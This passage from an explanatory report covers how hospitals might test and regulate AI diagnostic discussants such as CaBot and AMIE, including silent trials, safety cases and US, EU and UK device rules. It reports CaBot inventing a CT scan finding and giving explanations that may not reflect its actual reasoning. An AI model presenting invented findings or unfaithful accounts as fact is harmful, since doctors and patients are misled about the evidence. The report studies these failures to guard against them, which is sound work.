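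The two Kenyan studies are compatible. If diagnostic errors caused every treatment failure in the trial, and the tool prevented dangerous errors as often as harmless ones, the 16% drop in errors from the first study would prevent 16% of the failures, or about three per 1,000 patients. The real number would be lower, because treatment also fails for other reasons. The trial could rule out only a benefit of more than about 13 per 1,000, so it would probably have missed an effect this small.

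The effect is small because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may barely change outcomes for such patients. This suggests that a correct diagnosis should matter more for the patients CaBot is meant for, who are seriously ill and have gone years without an answer. Nobody has shown this yet, and some rare diseases have no treatment even when they are correctly diagnosed.

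Two weeks is also too short to see some of the benefit. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy's cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and he could have counted as a success.

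Outcome measures can also make better care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic may be content to get one they don't need. If a tool persuades clinicians not to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, more patients may go elsewhere even though their care has improved.

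For these reasons, finding no effect on outcomes is weak evidence against a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't justify relying on process measures instead. In Kenya, the process measure came from notes that the tool had helped to write. A stronger measure would use something the tool can't make look better, such as a diagnosis confirmed months later, as the AMIE study did for about half of its patients.

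CaBot's published evaluation is further removed from patient care, because nobody's care depended on its answers. The October 2026 results for Microsoft's MAI-DxO also came from a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Rodman's randomized trial of CaBot is meant to show that the system's performance is a real skill, and it could succeed without measuring whether any patient got the right treatment sooner.

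## What evidence should come before clinical use?

No AI discussant has yet passed the tests that would justify relying on it for a patient whose diagnosis is unknown. CaBot has done well on published cases and found some diagnoses from referral letters, which is roughly where testing for clinical use begins. Later stages cost more and eventually expose patients to risk, so a hospital should start each stage only after the system has passed the previous one.

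| Stage | Main measure | Comparison | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the intended use | A written statement of purpose, users and patients | Current practice for those patients | Nobody can say which decision the output should change |
| Local, unselected records | Correct diagnoses, dangerous omissions, invented findings | Doctors' own lists from the same records | The system misses dangerous diseases that the doctors caught |
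| Stress tests | Changes in the answer as the input gets worse | The same case with clean input | The system invents findings and no check catches them |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on live records | The score on old records, and the treating team's list | Accuracy drops and nobody can explain why |
| Small supervised study | Harmful suggestions, and how often doctors follow them | The supervising doctor's judgment | One serious harm that the system probably caused |
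| Controlled trial | Time to a correct diagnosis, serious harm, needless invasive tests | Doctors with their usual tools | More serious harm in the AI group |
| Monitoring after launch | The same measures, on a regular sample | The trial's results | Results fall below the agreed limit |

The hospital should set its limits, such as the largest drop in accuracy it will accept, before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

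### What is the tool for?

A tool's intended use is the purpose, users and patients its maker specifies for it. "Gives a senior doctor a second opinion on an adult inpatient who has no diagnosis after five days" is specific enough to test because it identifies which patients to include and which doctors the system has to improve on, whereas "helps with diagnosis" is too vague. Buckley and colleagues leave the question of how and when doctors should call for an AI second opinion to future studies, so a hospital that wanted one for its inpatients would have to write its own statement of intended use.

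Writing it provides no evidence of the tool's accuracy, but can stop a bad project before much money is spent. For example, the tool may add little if several specialists already see such patients within a day.

### The hospital's own records

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit Diagnosis*, tested four language models on consecutive patients at an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen, rather than cases chosen for their teaching value. They screened 199 patients and included 184. Each model diagnosed every patient twice, once from the first 24 hours of data and once from the full record of the stay with the doctors' stated conclusions removed. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 58% to 69% of cases with the first day's data and in 52% to 64% with the full record.

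Each model's accuracy fell with the extra information, although each drop was small enough to be chance. The two stages in Shenzhen also had separate correct answers, and the later ones may have been harder to match. But in CPC-Bench, accuracy rose as each case unfolded. A published case contains what its writer thought relevant, while a full hospital record includes so much else that the useful findings are harder to find. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that none of their ten tasks directly measures reasoning over long documents. A score on case reports is therefore a poor guide to how CaBot would perform on three weeks of inpatient notes.

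Scores in the Shenzhen study also depended heavily on the scoring rule. The best model, Qiyuan, got 118 patients right, but in 71 of these its answer did not match the exact diagnostic code, and the researchers accepted it as equivalent in meaning. If only exact matches counted, its score would fall from 64% to 26%. GPT-5.1 would drop from second place to last on the same counts, although Zheng and colleagues report that the ranking did not change. The looser rule is probably closer to what a doctor cares about, but a hospital should choose its scoring rule before running the test.

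Small pilots can also mislead. In a pilot with 30 patients, Qiyuan led GPT-5.1 by 18 percentage points, but in the full study the lead fell to five points and was not statistically significant.

Zheng and colleagues excluded patients without a definite diagnosis and those whose doctors could not resolve a disagreement. This made scoring possible, but a second-opinion service exists for exactly these patients. A hospital could include them in its test and ask a panel whether each of the system's suggestions was worth pursuing. Testing on old records still can't show how the system handles live data or what doctors do with its answers.

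### Making the input worse on purpose

Testers can take about 100 local cases with known answers and introduce problems that happen on real wards. They might remove the most informative scan, put the notes out of order, add a wrong working diagnosis or paste in another patient's blood result. They should change one thing at a time to tell what caused any change in the system's answer.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) reports a test of six models on 1,273 exam cases. The models diagnosed each case as a single question, in an ordinary conversation with a simulated patient, and in a conversation with a simulated patient whose thinking was biased. Accuracy in ordinary conversations differed from accuracy on single questions by at most six points. With biased patients, every model's accuracy fell markedly, a drop that tests without such patients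 would have missed.

If testers remove the scan that settled the diagnosis, a good system should widen its list of possible diagnoses and ask for a scan rather than keep its answer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the dangerous error in triage is a plausible, confident answer that closes the case before anyone has excluded a dangerous possibility. Testers should therefore count the dangerous diseases that disappear from the list, as well as any findings in the output that are not in the input. The second count would have caught CaBot's invented CT scan before any patient was involved.

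Stress tests show how a system can fail on bad input, but not how often such input occurs on wards. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires documented stress tests during the silent stage before a system can go further. Running them earlier saves effort, since a system that fails them needs redesigning anyway.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient records but the treating staff don't see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe one that went badly at first. Their model read kidney ultrasound images and predicted which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage. On held-back data from the original set of 294 patients, its AUC was 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without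 it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

On 150 new patients, the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger and more of their blockages were on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. A retrained version then scored 0.91 on another 202 patients.

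Clinicians would not have guessed that a file format could have this effect, and it did not lead to unnecessary operations on any infants. CaBot works mainly from text, so a similar problem might arise from a new template for nursing notes or a laboratory changing its units.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at a London children's hospital, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Each prediction could be checked when the child went home. A discussant's answer is harder to check, because an undiagnosed patient may not get a confirmed diagnosis for months, or ever. A silent trial of a discussant therefore needs a long follow-up and a panel to settle disputed cases.

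*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials and found that nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what clinicians on site found to be true. There is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

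The protocol for a silent trial also has to say when someone may tell the treating team about an output. A discussant might name a treatable disease that the team has missed, and withholding that would be hard to defend. One solution is for a doctor outside the team to read each output within a day and alert the team if a patient is in danger. These alerts would let the system influence care slightly, so the researchers would have to record every one.

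A silent trial can't show whether doctors would use the system well. *AI as an intervention* treats the silent trial as preparation for a randomized trial. Randomized trials are expensive, so developers should first find out how the model behaves under real conditions.

### The first patients

Google's AMIE study is a reasonable model for the first supervised use. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then paused recruitment as planned while hospital staff read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. They changed nothing and continued to 100 patients. After each conversation, the supervising physician stayed on the call to correct any mistakes AMIE had made.

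In a study of an AI discussant, a supervisor could check each opinion against the patient's record and remove any invented findings before the team sees it. The corrections would also show how often the system invents findings. A full-time supervisor is too expensive for routine use, so the study would also have to test whether ordinary users catch the same mistakes.

AMIE's supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. To see how much reassurance this gives, suppose each patient has a probability *p* of suffering some harm. The chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

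(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Patients, none harmed | Upper 95% limit | Chance of seeing no harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 | less than 0.01% |

AMIE's result is therefore compatible with needing to stop up to 3% of conversations, which would be about 44 of the 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study. A study of 100 patients can show that a system isn't extremely dangerous, but nine times out of ten it would miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

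The rule also assumes that someone notices every harm. If reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Some undiagnosed inpatients will suffer serious harm whatever anyone does, so a study of them will rarely have zero events. It will need a comparison group to show whether the system caused additional harm.

Researchers running a small study can learn more by counting events more common than patient injury, such as harmful advice that doctors followed. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a prospective study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. But 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those. That is about 4.6% of encounters, so researchers could expect four or five such cases in a study of 100 patients. Follow-up found that no patient was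 harmed, which shows that harmful advice is an imperfect proxy for injury.

### The controlled trial and after

A controlled trial compares patients whose doctors have the system with similar patients whose doctors don't. Doctors in the comparison group should keep the tools they normally use, including general chatbots, because the hospital needs to know what the system adds to those tools.

The Kenyan trial would have needed about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful benefit because most of its patients got better anyway. A trial in undiagnosed inpatients could be much smaller. If 30% of them now get a confirmed diagnosis within a month and the discussant raised this to 40%, a trial would need about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it randomized doctors instead of patients and made the same allowance as the Kenyan trial for patients who share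 a doctor, it would need about 1,060 patients in total. About 530 of them would be in the discussant group, too few to rule out a harm that affects one in 200 patients.

Many earlier trials of medical AI are weak. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes a review by Lam and colleagues of 39 randomized trials, 77% of which favoured AI. But 85% were limited by small samples, and only about a fifth had a low overall risk of bias.

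After launch, someone at the hospital has to be responsible for the system, collect complaints and have the power to switch it off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found repeated calls for such arrangements but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor or retire their models. To monitor an AI discussant, a doctor could check 20 randomly chosen opinions a month against the records and the eventual diagnoses. This would catch a large decline in performance within a few months, but not a rare error, so staff also need an easy way to report individual mistakes.

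### What the reporting standards require

Reporting standards are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a study. Four of them fit the stages above.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare. It lists 19 main items and 50 subitems, not all of which apply to every study. Researchers should report the model's name and version, the prompts, the intended users and the degree of human oversight. They should also report what happens when the input is poor or missing, as CaBot had trouble with such input.

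STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the test on local records. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or modified 18 items in an older standard. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes items on whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, whether the disease is as common among them as among the intended patients, and whether the outputs are stored so that others can audit them.

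DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first small studies with real users, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Vasey (2022) explains that such studies should measure performance at small scale, check safety, examine how people use the system and prepare for larger trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out the equivalent guideline for randomized trials, CONSORT-AI, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. CONSORT-AI adds items on the version of the AI system, how staff handled its inputs and outputs, and what errors it made.

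None of these standards certifies that a system is safe. Gallifant and colleagues state that their checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool". A study could comply in full while reporting that its cases were a convenience sample, that rare diseases were heavily overrepresented, and that the system invented findings in a tenth of cases.

The checklists are still useful because they make such weaknesses easy to find. Researchers often leave out items on them. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies in kidney medicine and found that many omitted details of the prompts and few discussed how the model would work in practice.

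### When the system changes

CaBot used o3 in the blinded comparison with experts and GPT-5.4 in the test on referral letters, so no single version has passed both. GPT-5.4 may well write better discussions than o3, but it could also invent findings more often or in ways that are harder to spot.

Versions can even change during a study. After 50 of AMIE's conversations, the team switched the base model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, which was a sensible judgment for a feasibility study with a doctor watching. But the switch split the 100 conversations without a stop into about 50 for each model, so the upper limit on the stop rate for either model alone is about 6%.

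Zheng and colleagues set their models to give the most predictable output, and the results were identical for the ten cases they repeated three times. They still warn that a provider could update a model without announcing it, so a hospital should insist on a fixed version and advance notice of any replacement.

How much retesting is needed depends on what has changed:

- **A new base model** calls for the local records and stress tests again, then a short silent run.
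- **New instructions or example cases** call for the stress tests, because CaBot's instructions are a plausible cause of its invented findings.
- **A new literature library or search method** calls for a check of the references and of some recently described diseases.
- **New record software, note templates or laboratory units** call for a silent check, as the ultrasound example shows.
- **New patients, users or purposes** send the hospital back to the intended use.
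- **A serious error or a drop in the monthly results** should pause the system until someone has found the cause.

The best way to compare a new base model with the old one is to run both on the same private set of local cases. Suppose each gets 120 of 200 right, but the new model solves 20 cases that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one solved. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but doctors who had learned when to trust the old model would now be wrong about some of those patients. Someone should read all 20 newly missed cases to see whether they have anything in common.

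A hospital cannot run a new randomized trial for every update, but it can use a safety case to decide which parts of its evidence a change has undermined.

### A safety case for one hospital

A safety case is a document that sets out a claim about a system's safety, the argument and evidence for it, and the doubts that remain. Hospitals in England's National Health Service already write them for software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a team that ran a chest X-ray system silently and used the results to prepare its safety case.

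People tend to skip the argument that connects the evidence to a claim of safety. The finding that o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of published cases is evidence, but it can't support a claim that o3 is safe on a ward without an explanation of why accuracy on published cases should lead to safety there.

A hospital where about ten inpatients a week still have no diagnosis after five days might want a discussant like CaBot to give the patients' senior doctors a second opinion. The hospital's main claim would be that using the system reduces serious harm to these patients. It would argue that the system will sometimes name a disease the team has missed, that its mistakes will rarely reach the patient, and that the hospital would notice if either stopped being true. The table breaks this argument into smaller claims.

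| Claim | Evidence so far | Remaining doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sometimes names a disease the doctors missed | CaBot named the disease or gene in 8 of 26 referral letters that did not mention it | Those patients had been referred after long illnesses and may differ from inpatients | Partly supported |
| It works on this hospital's records | Other models did fairly well on hospital records in Boston and Shenzhen | Neither test used CaBot | Not yet supported |
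| Invented findings do not reach the doctor | CaBot invented a CT scan, and no step in its design compares the talk with the case | How often this happens with full hospital notes | Evidence points the other way |
| Doctors reject its wrong suggestions | In the planted-error trial, physicians were right in perhaps 62% of the cases with bad advice | Rare diseases are harder to check | Not supported |
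| It does not lead to needless invasive tests | CaBot proposed a biopsy that most experts consider unnecessary | Whether a ward team would have ordered it | Not supported |
| The hospital would notice a decline | None until the hospital sets up its own monitoring | Some patients never get a confirmed diagnosis | The hospital must show this itself |

On this evidence, the hospital should not show the system's opinions to doctors treating patients. It could reasonably start a silent trial, in which those doctors never see the opinions. For that, the system only has to be promising enough to study, and its mistakes can't affect treatment.

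The hospital could also change the design so that its argument depends less on the weak claims. It could use CaBot's written differential without the narrated talk and add something CaBot lacks, an automatic check of findings against the record. Doctors could list their own diagnoses before seeing CaBot's, and a specialist could approve any invasive test that only the discussant had suggested. The silent trial would then test the claims about local records and invented findings, and the supervised study would test the claims about doctors and invasive tests.

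If the supplier later replaced the base model, the first five claims would need rechecking, but the hospital's monitoring arrangements would not. This is more manageable than starting again, and safer than assuming that a better model is better in every respect.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. They can collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached, and a neat table makes this harder to see. The hospital should ask someone with no stake in the project to look for evidence against each claim.

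### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and patients with no diagnosis suffer in the meantime. The imaginary hospital has about 500 such patients a year. Suppose an AI discussant would give 10% of them a correct diagnosis that their doctors would otherwise have missed, and would seriously harm 2%. A year's delay would leave 50 patients without that diagnosis and spare ten from serious harm, and many patients would prefer not to wait. If it seriously harmed 10%, the delay would look wise. Nobody knows either percentage for CaBot. A silent trial could give a rough estimate of the percentage it would correctly diagnose within a year, which is a good reason to start one soon.

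Doctors already use general chatbots. If a hospital waits for trials to finish before adopting a diagnostic AI system, its staff may keep consulting a chatbot that nobody has tested on the hospital's patients and whose answers nobody records. This is a strong argument for giving doctors a monitored tool early. The risk is that they would trust an official tool more than a chatbot on their phone, and check it less.

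A discussant should face a harder test than other medical AI because it can propose any disease and any test, which gives it more ways to go wrong than a tool that looks for one abnormality on a scan. Supporters can fairly question this, since researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorized in the US, and only 2.5% of the devices have links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay (2026). But these numbers mainly show how little is known about those devices' benefits.

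The most practical objection is that the model may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. At ten patients a week, the imaginary hospital would need about two years to enrol 1,060 patients, and its supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Some results would still apply to a newer model. Penda's clinicians left many red alerts unresolved until managers coached them, and clinicians would probably do the same with a better model. The accuracy figures and the rate of invented findings would not carry over.

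A hospital can widen access in stages as evidence accumulates. A few specialists in undiagnosed disease might use the AI system first, followed by senior doctors on selected wards. If the wards start in a random order, those still waiting serve as the comparison group, and every ward eventually gets the system unless the results are bad. The analysis has to account for other changes over the same months, such as a winter flu season.

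Another option is a continuous trial, which has no fixed end. Several hospitals randomize patients or doctors between usual care and the current version, and add each new version once it has passed the earlier stages. Ten hospitals that each enrol ten patients a week would reach 1,000 in ten weeks, fast enough to test a model while people still use it. Once a version has clearly helped patients, later versions can be compared with it instead of with usual care.

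Frequent updates would still leave few patients for each version. To rule out a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, the hospitals would need about 3,000 patients using the same version without a case. Even if every patient at all ten hospitals used it, that would take 30 weeks. The hospitals could reach that number sooner by combining results from several versions, but only if they had good reason to think the versions make the same kinds of mistakes.

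## Which rules apply, and who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis?

The same AI discussant can be an unregulated teaching aid in a lecture hall and a medical device on a ward. Device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom starts from intended use, so the maker's stated purpose matters more than what the software can do. When a diagnosis is wrong, the doctor who acted on it is usually the easiest to blame, but the hospital and the developer may also be liable.

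CaBot's makers offer it for education and research, which should keep it outside device law as long as that is its real purpose. But the software accepts any new case and can't distinguish a patient who recovered years ago from one waiting for treatment. US regulators can look beyond a disclaimer to a product's advertising, design and distribution, so labeling CaBot "for education" would offer its makers little protection if they promoted it as a second opinion for undiagnosed patients.

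One doctor using CaBot at the bedside doesn't make it a medical device. But that doctor would have to explain why they relied on a tool that its makers say is not ready for patient care.

### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016, Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exemption. According to National Law Review, FDA made the main changes on 6 January without seeking public comment. It issued a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it is the best indication of which products FDA will not regulate.

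Software has to meet all four of these criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
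4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

CaBot accepts images, so a clinical version with the same features would fail the first criterion. FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, and it treats software that analyzes them as a device even if the software only ranks possible diagnoses. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so a discussant could still qualify for the exemption if it read a description of the lung nodules in the Löfgren case rather than examining the scan. This distinction is reasonable, given how much worse o3 did on images than on text.

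Removing the image upload might not stop a system from counting as a device. FDA also counts repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record, or a day's series of heart enzyme results. But it allows non-device software to interpret a hospital patient's daily blood tests. FDA acknowledges a continuum between these cases, and an inpatient's full record contains data from all along it. A text-only discussant that reads such a record could therefore be a device. So could a system like DeepRare when it analyses a file of a patient's genetic variants.

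CaBot's case summaries and journal abstracts fit the second criterion easily, but the base model's knowledge is harder to classify. FDA expects medical information to come from sources that others can verify. For example, FDA says a tool that drafts a radiology report with a specific diagnosis is a device if nobody can trace the information behind the diagnosis to accepted sources. FDA doesn't explain whether knowledge learned from undisclosed training data counts as information the model uses.

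The third criterion allows a ranked list of diagnoses but not a specific diagnosis that replaces the doctor's judgment. In the 2026 revision, FDA relaxed this by saying it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. One of its examples closely resembles a text-only discussant. In that example, the software produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may name a single disease if the alternatives are "highly improbable". A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the result.

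This relaxed policy is of limited help to makers of discussants, because doctors want a second opinion mainly when more than one answer is plausible. FDA doesn't explain how a maker should decide that only one answer is appropriate. The policy is also weaker than an exemption, because the software is still legally a device and FDA could start enforcing the rules again.

To be exempt, software must also give its recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, so a commercial version of AMIE, which suggests diagnoses to patients before they see a doctor, would not be exempt.

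### Does a persuasive narration count as independent review?

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how its maker developed and validated it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the doctor.

Two of the FDA's examples show why a tool may count as a medical device. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It counts as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose what information it used from the patient's record, how independent its development and validation data were, or which variables most influenced its recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression. It counts as a device partly because doctors can't get the full reports of the studies it relies on.

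CaBot's talk does better than these tools in some ways, because it sets out an argument and cites papers. But in the twisted-stomach case, it described a CT scan that nobody had mentioned instead of pointing out that there was no scan. Its explanation also may not be faithful, so a doctor can't be sure that the variables it mentions are the ones that influenced the diagnosis.

A maker could fairly reply that the legal test is what the software is meant to enable, and that FDA accepts other ways of enabling a review. Doctors can check a colleague's argument against the patient's record even though they can't observe the colleague's thinking. Older software can also mislead doctors. A commentator quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* concedes that a doctor may miss a language model's wrong recommendation, but points out that a conventional risk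 calculator can also have a bug.

This reply works better for CaBot's written differential than for its talk. A doctor could check the text if it linked every finding to a line in the record, attached the full papers and listed what was missing. The narrated talk alone shouldn't qualify, because it presents an argument without giving the doctor an easy way to check the facts.

FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, on the grounds that automation bias gets worse when doctors have no time to consider other information. This would rule out emergency triage, where o1 had its largest lead over physicians. But more time doesn't solve the problem, since wrong advice still lowered physicians' scores in the planted-error trial, where they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that doctors can review the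 advice. Such a test for a discussant should include planted errors.

The table applies the criteria to different uses of the same system.

| Use | Likely status in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching with a solved case | Not a device | Its purpose is not to diagnose a patient |
| Non-urgent second opinion for doctors, text only | Possibly exempt | Depends on whether doctors can review the basis |
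| The same, with scans or heart tracings | Device | It analyses images or signals |
| Emergency triage | Device | Doctors have too little time to review the advice |
| Diagnosis given directly to patients | Device | The user is not a health professional |

After notice and a comment period, the US health secretary can withdraw a software function's exemption if the secretary finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

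### Has any regulator authorized a language model for diagnosis?

FDA has not. It has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative AI device, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive. (Generative AI produces new text or images, and includes language models.)

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with diabetes manage their insulin, seems to contradict this. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), and its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". But UpDoc doesn't diagnose. As the law firm Steptoe explains, its language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The spokesperson may not have counted UpDoc because the language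 model doesn't make the medical decision.

Another easily misread announcement came in September 2026, when FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the software as a tool for detecting and locating abnormalities, a much narrower job than explaining a patient's whole illness. The software went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

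Software that drafts radiology reports is closer to a discussant. FDA gave Aidoc's tool for chest X-rays a "breakthrough" designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), and its rival Harrison.ai announced the same for its own software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with FDA and faster review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product.

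FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from the usual authorization before sale while they collect real-world data. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. A similar pilot could suit a discussant, but patients would be exposed to the discussant before FDA had judged whether it was safe and effective.

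Europe has gone further than this, and Prof. Valmed, the language-model tool in the ALLIANCE trial, is certified for sale in the European Union. EU law requires makers to carry out a clinical evaluation, but for most software this doesn't have to include a randomized trial showing that doctors diagnose better with it. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's diagnoses would improve, and in ALLIANCE the tool did not make physicians more accurate.

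### How FDA's approach might change

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI. FDA stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and doesn't propose any policy change. The paper leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

A generative system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so FDA suggests a "competency-based assessment", somewhat like the way licensing bodies assess doctors. This could use benchmarks before a product goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring.

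The comparison with doctors is only partly reassuring, because after passing their exams, new doctors spend years under supervision before they work alone, and their colleagues can ask them to explain their thinking. An AI discussant with an excellent score on published cases has only passed the equivalent of the exams. If FDA accepted less evidence before launch, it would need reliable reports from hospitals after launch, and these are hard to produce for patients who never get a confirmed diagnosis.

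FDA also proposes letting companies such as OpenAI voluntarily give it confidential files about their base models. This might let FDA see what was in a model's training data, which CaBot's own developers cannot see. But filing would not shift responsibility to the base model's supplier. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any use, and that the company making the medical device would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

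*GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that more than 500 comments came in, with competing views on how to regulate these devices. Until FDA decides, many companies are staying with products that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative tools. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that no one really wants to be the test case.

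### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis. Such software is normally in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or higher. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the rules. A text-only discussant that was exempt in the US would still need this certificate to be sold in the EU.

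The AI Act adds to these rules by classing an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act specifically requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

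These high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The original start date was 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so the delay doesn't allow a maker to sell an uncertified discussant.

An "approve" button alone would not meet the AI Act's oversight requirement. Physicians in the AMIE oversight study had one, and their edits still worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it. A maker that follows the Act's oversight rules gives doctors the means to catch mistakes, but only a test with real users can show whether doctors actually catch them.

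### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, while Northern Ireland largely follows EU device law. As in the EU, software for diagnosing individual patients generally counts as a medical device. The agency accepts many products with an EU certificate.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two further standards, which cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

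Two standards are useful because the manufacturer and the hospital can control different things. For CaBot, the manufacturer's log should include invented findings and describe the check that removes them. The hospital would have to consider what happens if that check fails on a night shift, when a junior doctor reads the output with no senior colleague nearby. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy, so a carefully documented system could still diagnose poorly.

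### Who is responsible?

Courts generally judge a doctor by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation. They have had little opportunity to apply this test to advice from a language model, so any account of how they will apply it is partly prediction.

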